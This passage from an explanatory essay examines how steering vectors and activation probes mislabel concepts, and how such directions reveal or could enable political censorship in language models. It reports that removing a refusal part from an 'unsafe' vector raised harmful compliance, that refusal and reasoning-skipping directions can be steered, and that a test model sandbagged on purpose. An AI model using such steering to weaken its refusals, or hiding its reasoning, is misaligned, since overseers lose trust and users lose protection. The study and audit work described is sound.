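| Prompted to be dreadful but not evil | 18.71 | About as high as the steered answers |

One of the dreadful answers, to a question about how to become powerful, called the pursuit of power "a grim mirage". The answer is gloomy but doesn't recommend anything wicked. Someone using the vector to detect evil would get many false alarms from answers like this one.

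The sycophancy vector gave much the same result. Answers that were warm but not sycophantic scored high along it, although they were rated 55.37 for sycophancy, compared with 89.13 for steered answers. Mystical answers also scored high along a third vector, for making things up, but their rating for that trait did not fall much, so this result is less clear.

The researchers conclude that the "evil" vector is better described as a dread vector that leads to evil when nothing prevents it. Their experiment is convincing evidence that the vector is not specific to evil, but weaker evidence for the new name. Answers prompted to be evil but not dreadful scored only slightly lower along the vector, so it may contain much of both dread and evil. The researchers also warn against comparing the exact positions, because they used one detailed prompt for the dreadful answers and five vaguer ones for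 the original evil answers.

One commenter on the published experiment thought the evil answers sounded like a theatrical villain, whereas actual evil people mostly talk like everyone else. On this view, the vector may represent its contrast set quite well, and the mistake was to label those answers "evil". Commenters also argued that warmth is close to what people had already been calling sycophancy, so the sycophancy vector may be roughly right.

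Another commenter thought the main lessons were that steering vectors contain a lot of unintended meaning and that it is hard to train new words that a model describes faithfully. They also asked how the answers differed in other directions. This matters because a position along one vector reduces the thousands of numbers in an activation to one. Dreadful answers and evil answers can have the same position along that vector and still be easy to separate using the rest of the activation. The model may therefore distinguish evil from dread even though this vector does not.

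### How steering vectors vary

If a vector stands for a single property, steering with it should have a similar effect on different inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about the personality and attitudes of AI assistants. The effects varied widely, and in several sets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the questions.

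Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A, and others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the data so that each was the desired answer equally often. Balancing keeps the letter out of the average difference, but a vector's effect can still depend on the letter. Similarly, a toxicity vector from a contrast set with balanced profanity might work better on profane text than on clean text.

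The prompt format also affects the vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours using seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the formats compared, although all seven formats worked about equally well on average. Random variation can't explain these differences, because vectors built from different samples of 200 or more examples in the same format had similarities above 0.99.

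A vector can therefore be very stable and still depend heavily on how the experimenter worded the prompts. With only one prompt format, the experimenter cannot tell which part of the vector comes from the behaviour and which from the wording.

In Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. We'd expect this if a model handled insults, threats and identity attacks separately.

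If the activation differences between toxic texts and their harmless counterparts all point the same way, that is not evidence that the direction is specific to toxicity. If every toxic text were profane and every harmless counterpart were clean, the differences could still agree, and the resulting vector would mix hostility with profanity.

### Splitting a vector into parts

A mixed vector can be split into its parts, as an alternative to building a pure one. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) match each token activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and take the difference. They then train a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on these differences. About four features are active for any one difference, and each feature is a candidate part of the original vector. To name a part, they steer the model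 with it and have a language model describe how the answers change.

In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the method split an "unsafe" vector, built from dangerous and safe answers, into parts that included hacking, disinformation, grooming and advice on avoiding detection. Another part made the model claim that a request was illegal, which models do when they refuse to help.

This could explain why steering with the whole vector had surprisingly little effect. In three of the four layers tested, two in Llama and two in a Qwen model, it left the model no more willing to answer harmful requests than before. The researchers then removed a refusal part from each vector and measured harmful compliance on a scale from 0 to 1:

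| Model and layer | Unsteered | Whole "unsafe" vector | Refusal part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layer | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, later layer | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, middle layer | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, later layer | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The large increase in Qwen's middle layer is good evidence that this "unsafe" vector contained something that had the opposite effect from what its name implies. The evidence from the later layers is much weaker.

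The parts also had more consistent effects than the whole vectors. Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main change that steering made to each answer, then measured how similar the names were. They tested the unsafe vectors and vectors built from medical text, and the parts were more consistent on average in seven of eight cases. The exception was an "unsafe" vector that was already narrow. It mostly made Qwen write about cyberattacks, so its label was much broader than its effect.

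Some of the improvement came from using language models to discard parts that were irrelevant or hard to describe. The parts also depend on the autoencoder, which can learn separate features for insults and threats even when the model has a general category for both. Splitting a toxicity vector could therefore reveal confounds such as profanity, but the model could still have a general category of toxicity even if none of the parts matched it.

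### Whether an impure vector can still be useful

Many engineers don't need a vector that responds only to the trait it is named for. Anthropic proposes using persona vectors to monitor changes in a model's personality, prevent unwanted changes, and find the training data that would cause them. If a person reviews every alert, a vector that responds to both evil and dread may be good enough, as long as it rarely misses anything evil.

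Whether a mixed direction is good enough depends on where people use it. In the two-number model, the mixed direction (1, 1.4) wrongly flags the 10% of harmless texts that are profane. On a forum where 60% of harmless comments contain friendly swearing, it would wrongly flag that 60% at the same threshold. The balanced direction (1, 0), with a threshold of 0.5, would flag no harmless texts in either place. Testing the mixed direction on the original collection would not reveal its higher error rate on the forum.

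The same applies to steering. The developer of a children's app might be happy for a toxicity vector to remove all swearing too. But the same vector could be harmful in a service that helps people respond to abuse if it stopped the model from quoting or discussing the abuse.

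## Using the same technique on political speech

The subtraction used to find a toxicity direction can be applied to any label. If an experimenter sorts texts into "critical of the government" and "not critical", it gives a direction for that label, and what the direction represents is just as uncertain. Researchers have built such directions for political subjects. Their results help show whether political labels fit a model's own categories any better than "toxicity" does, and how useful the technique would be to someone who wanted to suppress lawful speech.

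### Political sensitivity in nine models

Frank studied nine models with downloadable weights, from four Chinese developers and Microsoft. The contrast set paired 24 questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive with 24 matched questions on other subjects. The sensitive questions were about Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping, Hong Kong and COVID. Probes separated the two groups perfectly, but they also fit shuffled labels perfectly.

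Training a probe on five topics and testing it on the sixth gave better evidence. In eight models, these probes were right 93.8% to 100% of the time at whichever layer did best on the test. Most models lost little accuracy in a range of layers fixed beforehand, but GLM-4-9B fell to 78.8% and Phi-4-mini to 83.3%. The tests were also very small. Frank lists one sensitive question each for Hong Kong and COVID, and the numbers for the six topics add up to 24 questions instead of 48, so the exact sizes are unclear.

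The sensitive questions were also all about China or its ruling party. A probe that detected this subject could pass the test on every topic, just as a profanity detector can recognise threats it was never trained on. A better contrast set would include uncontroversial questions about China, such as how long the Yangtze is. In the follow-up *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found that the same keyword received different scores in differently framed questions. The direction therefore responds to more than single words, but it may still not represent sensitivity.

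Human reviewers also classified 32 answers from each of four models to sensitive questions in Chinese. An answer could belong to several categories. Frank collected half of the answers after removing an unrelated, non-political direction from the models, which did not change the results.

| Model | Probe accuracy on unseen topics | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
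| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Probes detected political sensitivity about equally well in Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but Qwen2.5 nearly always answered with propaganda and Phi-4-mini rarely did. An accurate probe for political sensitivity is therefore not evidence that a model censors. Frank uses the term "routing" for whatever turns a detected subject into a particular kind of answer, and argues that developers train it into models separately from detection.

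Frank also reports that the political directions of Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B had a cosine similarity of 0.004, and that Qwen's direction did not work in GLM. We'd expect a similarity near zero even if both models represented the same concept, because training two models separately doesn't make their activation dimensions correspond. Anyone using such a direction would have to build a new one for each model.

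### Removing the political direction

If the models use this direction, removing it should change their answers. Frank tested this in four models and concluded that three of them then answered factually, but the measured effect was small. Human raters judged 15 of 32 answers from GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini to be accurate before the removal and 17 of 32 after it. Evasive answers fell from six to four. Differences of two answers could easily be chance, and few answers were evasive to begin with.

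Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate, while 59% gave the wrong event or date. For example, the model substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Another 19% were incoherent, so the intervention may sometimes have been too strong. However, removing a direction for harmful requests from the same model produced no wrong events, so general damage to the model is not a good explanation for those errors. More likely, the political direction encoded both knowledge of the events and their sensitivity. A difference of means would combine the two, because the sensitive questions differed from the controls in both respects.

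A narrow label worked better than a broad one. In Qwen3-8B, removing a direction built only from Tiananmen questions eliminated nearly all refusals on that topic, but removing a direction built from eight sensitive topics lowered refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. The model may therefore be closer to having a category for Tiananmen than a category for political sensitivity in general, much as a model might handle insults and threats separately.

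Frank also compared the political directions with directions built from harmful and harmless requests. In four of five models, the two were nearly at right angles. In an early layer of GLM-4, their similarity was 0.93 with the original political questions but only 0.16 with a broader set. Whether political sensitivity resembled harmfulness in this model depended on which questions Frank used to define "political".

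### Refusals, slanted answers and skipped reasoning

Looking for censorship by counting refusals can miss a model that answers with propaganda. Frank asked four generations and sizes of Qwen 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and had Google's Gemini score the non-refusals from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party talking points).

| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
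| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of protesters at Kent State. Refusals fell to zero while the slant increased, but this trend is less certain than the slant. Refusals rose before they fell, the numbers are small, and Gemini also classified two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as resembling refusals. The average slant was already close to the maximum in 2024.

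Gemini is an unreliable judge of these answers. In a related task, it classified 43 answers as evasive in the Party's favour, but a human rater agreed on only 14. Nobody checked the scores of 5.00 against human ratings. Still, the human reviewers found that 94% of Qwen2.5's answers were propaganda, so Gemini's errors are unlikely to explain the whole slant.

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found another sign of censorship in three models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They compared 513 harmful requests with 1,455 politically sensitive ones.

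| Model size | Refused, harmful | Refused, sensitive | Skipped reasoning, harmful | Skipped reasoning, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 7% | 25% | 2% | 60% |
| 7 billion | 23% | 32% | 5% | 75% |
| 32 billion | 26% | 44% | 3% | 75% |

The models often skipped their reasoning but still answered, and those answers tended to follow the Chinese government's position. The researchers call this "thought suppression". The exact rates don't apply to political questions in general, because people had chosen these prompts as likely to trigger censorship, some of them because an earlier Qwen model had refused them. But that selection doesn't easily explain why the models skipped their reasoning so much more often on these prompts than on harmful requests.

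Cyberey and Evans also found directions associated with refusing and with skipping the reasoning, and showed that steering could make either behaviour more or less common. Steering toward refusal raised the average probability of refusing an ordinary harmless request from 3% or less to at least 93% in six of eight models. A censor could use this direction to silence a model, but the model would also refuse ordinary requests, such as for a recipe, because the direction represents refusal and not a political subject.

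### "Left" and "right" as labels

Political labels have the same validity problem as toxicity labels, because people can use the same word to mean different things. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues give the example of France's National Front, which people commonly call far right although it supported some left-leaning economic policies. Anyone building a contrast set labelled "left" and "right" would have to put those policies on one side or the other.

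Hu and colleagues therefore divided politics into four scales from an online political quiz, and built a separate contrast set for each: equality or markets, global or national interests, liberty or authority, and progress or tradition. In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, a left-leaning vector from one scale and a right-leaning vector from another had a correlation of 0.85, so they were almost interchangeable there. By layer 28, their correlation was −0.17. A single "left" direction built from layer 8 could therefore also represent something right-leaning.

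The four scales were the same in both layers, so the change from 0.85 to −0.17 must come from the model's processing, although the researchers credit the scales with separating the concepts. A different comparison does support the scales. A probe trained on one left–right axis seemed adequate on familiar statements but did worse than the four specialised probes on questions from other political tests. Similarly, a toxicity probe can work on one website and fail on another.

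A single axis can order political positions within one subject. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) tested two models on texts about globalisation and the economy and found that left, centre and right fell in rough order along one direction for each subject. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' results, because the order could be clear within economics and still give no information about someone's views on policing.

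Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used party membership instead of opinions as the label for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and trained a probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for the difference of means. Party is an unusually clear label, but it is less clear what the probe detects. Each member wrote many tweets, so unless the training and test sets contained different members, the probe could partly have detected individual writers. It could also have detected which party was attacking the current administration.

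Steering with this direction often had the expected effect. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be more equitable when steered towards the Democratic side, and that it would be a nightmare for taxpayers when steered towards the Republican side. But in two of Tam's five published political examples, steering had the opposite effect. Steering towards the Republican side produced an argument against repealing Obamacare, and steering towards the Democratic side produced one against adding seats to the Supreme Court.

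Steering also had side effects. The model invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians who roughly fitted the side it was pushed towards. Asked for good places to live in the United States, it suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed towards the Democrats, and cheaper cities such as Omaha and Tulsa when pushed towards the Republicans. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. Removing the direction didn't make the model neutral. Some answers still leaned left, and its answer on Medicare for All leaned right.

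Tam acknowledges that the direction is just whatever separates the two parties' tweets, but argues that its effects show that it is a genuine feature of the model. The effects are decent evidence that the model's output depends on something along this direction. Given the reversed answers and the invented quotations, "party" is at best an approximate name for it.

### The argument that the technique helps censors

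The argument for worrying about this technique has four premises:

1. The method accepts any label.
2. It is cheap enough to use with hundreds of labels.
3. Whoever runs a model can apply it without the users seeing.
4. Some of the people who run or regulate models want to suppress political speech.

If all four are true, someone could add a detector for government criticism to a popular chatbot and have it log, redirect or block the conversations it flags.

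The method accepts any label, since the subtraction gives a direction even for shuffled labels. A censor also needs the direction to work on new texts. The political studies show that this is often possible, and researchers have also succeeded with much odder concepts. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that a team from MIT and the University of California San Diego searched for 512 concepts, including "fear of marriage", "fan of Boston" and "conspiracy theorist", and could strengthen or weaken them in a model's answers. Most of these are easier to define than "subversive" or "extremist", so the method may succeed less often with contested political labels.

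The technique takes little work to apply. The team used about 100 prompts with each concept and 100 without it, and published its code. An earlier paper, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), used as few as 64 labelled prompts for some concepts. It tested detectors for toxicity, among other things, and reports that they can easily be added to a running model. Someone with a language model to write the examples could prepare a new political label in an afternoon.

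Running the detectors also takes little computation. An 8-billion-parameter model does about 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token. Scoring an activation of 4,096 numbers along one direction takes about 8,000 more, so 512 directions at one layer would add about 4 million, or less than 0.03% of the model's own computation. At all 32 layers, they would still add less than 1%. These percentages assume that the model is already processing the text, as it is in a chatbot. A social media platform that doesn't already run its users' posts through a language model would have to add all 16 billion operations per token, and might prefer a small text classifier.

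Users of a chatbot normally see only its text, so they can't tell whether a probe is scoring their messages. An operator could quietly sort users by their apparent politics without changing the output. This kind of surveillance is harder to detect than censorship by steering, which changes the answers. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call political steering "undetectable". Outsiders can compare the steered answers with answers to matched questions or, if the model is public, with those of an unmodified copy. They could also notice invented quotations or the wrong historical events.

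Some governments and companies clearly have a motive to use the technique on political speech. China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, tell providers to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites ethnic hatred or violence, and also content that harms the country's image. A direction built from examples of everything on such a list could combine abuse with ordinary criticism of the government and still have a name like "harmful content".

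### What governments and companies already do

Censors have other techniques, so none of this shows that they need this one. In September 2025, the Chinese company Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's model that it had modified with Zhejiang University. The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* reports that the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" against problems including toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to crime. DeepSeek apparently was not involved in the project.

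*Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Huawei's technique was additional training, which required 1,000 of the company's AI chips. The success rate fell to 40% when people disguised their requests with role-play or codes. These figures are Huawei's own, and the success rate combines toxic and political content into one score. Huawei also said that the model's general performance dropped by less than 1%, but that doesn't tell us how many harmless political questions it refuses.

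Training must also explain the slanted answers in Frank's main study, because Frank ran downloaded copies of the models, without any filter a company might add to its own service. Companies can use both training and filters. Several Qwen models gave too many errors to test when Frank accessed them over the internet, possibly because of an extra filter or ordinary technical faults.

In the United States, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told federal agencies to buy only language models that followed two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order does not restrict what private users may read or write, and it lets companies choose how to comply. They could retrain a model, change its standing instructions or steer its activations. All three would require someone to decide which answers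 are "neutral", and the results for "left" and "right" suggest that people would disagree about many of those answers.

Companies use activation probes in real products, but for a different purpose. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems that look for attempts to get around a model's safeguards, using a probe that needs little compute to check requests first. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, so even companies with large budgets have trouble making a probe work outside its training conditions.

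| Case | Aim | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Block toxic, political and criminal content | Additional training |
| Qwen and DeepSeek models in Frank's study | Give approved answers on Chinese politics | Training |
| China's rules | Make AI reflect "socialist values" | Left to the provider |
| US executive order | Make models bought by agencies neutral | Left to the company |
| Probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Detect misuse | Reading activations |

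Researchers and journalists did not find a deployed activation method aimed at political speech in any of these cases. This is somewhat reassuring, although such a method would be hard to detect from outside. Governments do require political restrictions, and companies have separately made activation probes work in products.

The technique would mainly make censorship faster and more flexible. Changing a behaviour learned in training requires retraining the model, whereas an operator could add a new direction during a protest and remove it a week later. The operator could also vary its strength by user. Cyberey and Evans describe a service that refuses more for children and less for business customers, and the same setting could depend on a user's country or apparent politics. This would be convenient for a government that already controls what models learn, but more useful to an organisation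 that runs somebody else's model and can't afford to retrain it.

### Whether a bad label makes the risk smaller

Many directions don't represent what they are named for, and their errors affect the speech of people a censor isn't targeting. A censor who relies on such a direction will also miss much of what they want to suppress. For example, Qwen3-8B's talk of Pearl Harbor would not help a government control the story of Tiananmen.

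Suppose a platform wants to hide posts that incite violence at demonstrations, a goal most people would accept. It collects a contrast set in which 90% of the inciting posts and 5% of the others mention the police. The resulting direction responds only to mentions of the police. It is 92.5% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of inciting and other posts, and the platform uses it on a million posts a day, of which 1,000 incite violence.

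| Posts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting violence | 1,000 | 900 |
| Other posts | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,850 |

Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged posts incite violence. The others include complaints about police conduct, praise for officers and reports of stolen bicycles. Nobody at the platform wanted to suppress political speech, but it would remove people's criticism of the police because of a label that doesn't fit what they wrote. Early toxicity classifiers similarly flagged harmless posts because they contained identity words or dialect.

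The invalid label also makes the platform less effective at its stated aim. If people inciting violence learn to write "the blue team" instead of "the police", the detector will miss them but still flag everyone else who writes normally. Over time, a growing share of the people flagged would be ones who weren't inciting violence.

Whether this discourages the operator depends on whom the errors harm. A company that loses customers when its chatbot refuses harmless questions has a reason to fix the label. A government that wants people to avoid politics altogether may not mind the errors, and could even find a vague direction more useful than a precise one, because people who can't predict what will be flagged tend to say less.

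The name can also protect the operator from criticism, because a "toxicity filter" is easier to defend than a filter for criticism of the police, even if both remove the same posts. An operator could exploit this by adding political texts to the toxic side of a contrast set. The inaccurate name would then help the censorship work, and high accuracy on the operator's own labels would not reveal it.

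So invalid labels probably make precise political censorship harder and careless or indiscriminate censorship more likely. The second effect matters more for people whose lawful speech resembles the targeted speech.

### Using activations to expose censorship

The same methods can help people find out what a model suppresses. In Cyberey and Evans's study, the models that skipped their reasoning sometimes gave fuller answers after steering, which shows that they still contained the information. A journalist or researcher could use such results to distinguish a model that lacks information about an event from one that has it but suppresses it. They would need to check the answers against other sources, since Qwen3-8B gave an invented history.

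*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether auditors could find censored subjects from activations without reading any answers. The method ranks groups of prompts by how suspicious the model's activations look. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.16. The method scored 0.30 or 0.54 for Qwen2.5, depending on how the researchers measured the difference, and 0.21 or 0.22 for a DeepSeek model. For comparison, it scored 0.87 or 0.94 for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests.

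The signal for Qwen2.5 is real but modest, and DeepSeek's is barely better than chance. One possible reason is that training may have changed how these models discuss an entire country, rather than adding a rare hidden behaviour with a clear trigger. In that case, no small group of prompts might stand out.

Exposing censorship with activations also requires access to them. Anyone can download Qwen2.5 and inspect its activations, but if a company keeps a model on its own servers, only the company can do this. The public therefore gets the benefits of transparency mostly from open models.

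### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is for operators to publish what their labels mean. For an activation direction, this requires releasing the contrast set, including the comparison texts, or at least a representative sample. A written definition is not enough because the direction depends on the texts and their ratings, which may not follow the definition. With the texts, readers could check whether every "inciting" post mentions the police. Publication would also help people evade the detector, which is good for lawful dissenters but a serious problem when the target is a real threat.

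Error rates by viewpoint would catch problems that a definition can't. Suppose a detector for abuse is run on 10,000 harmless posts, most of them by government supporters:

| Harmless posts | Number | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Criticising the government | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 290 | 2.9% |

If an operator reported only the overall error rate of 2.9%, the detector would look good, but it is 20 times as likely to flag a harmless critic as a harmless supporter. Somebody has to decide which posts are harmless, and supporters and critics may disagree. Reporting the error rates under each side's labels would show how much the conclusion depends on who labels the posts.

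Frank's matched questions partly avoid this difficulty. A tester who asks about both Tiananmen and Kent State doesn't need to say how much criticism is acceptable, only that the model should treat the two questions alike. Of the 46 models screened, 38 gave usable results, and 29 of those censored both kinds of question at about the same rate. Four censored the questions about China more often, by 21 to 74 percentage points. Three of these came from Chinese companies, and the fourth was Amazon's Nova.

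Such comparisons need many questions. When Frank went from eight pairs to 32, the gap for the Chinese model Kimi-K2 fell from 88 points to 9, and the gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74. Even with 32 pairs, chance can produce a gap of up to about 24 points if a model refuses around half of the questions. If a detector wrongly flags about 10% of harmless posts, measuring the gap between two viewpoints to within 5 points takes roughly 280 posts from each.

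Outside audits can check whether the published definitions and error rates are accurate. Useful audits have to examine the content of answers as well as refusals, since the newest Qwen models in Frank's study refused nothing and still gave slanted answers. They also have to test the languages people use with the model. GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused about a fifth of those asked in Chinese. Because automated judges overcount political evasion, auditors also need human raters, preferably with different politics. Two raters in Frank's study agreed well on what was propaganda but only moderately on what was evasive.

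An audit of the answers alone can detect unequal treatment but not its cause, and it can't detect a probe that only records what users write. To find either, auditors would need to see which directions the operator uses, what happens when a text scores highly on each, and who can add new ones. They would also need to inspect the live service, because a downloaded copy of the model won't include directions the operator adds later.

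Published definitions and error rates work best against honest mistakes, such as the platform that unknowingly built a detector for the police. An operator who wants to hide political censorship can publish one contrast set and use another, and only an auditor with access to the running system could discover the switch. An audit would not help if the government demanding the censorship also chose the auditor.
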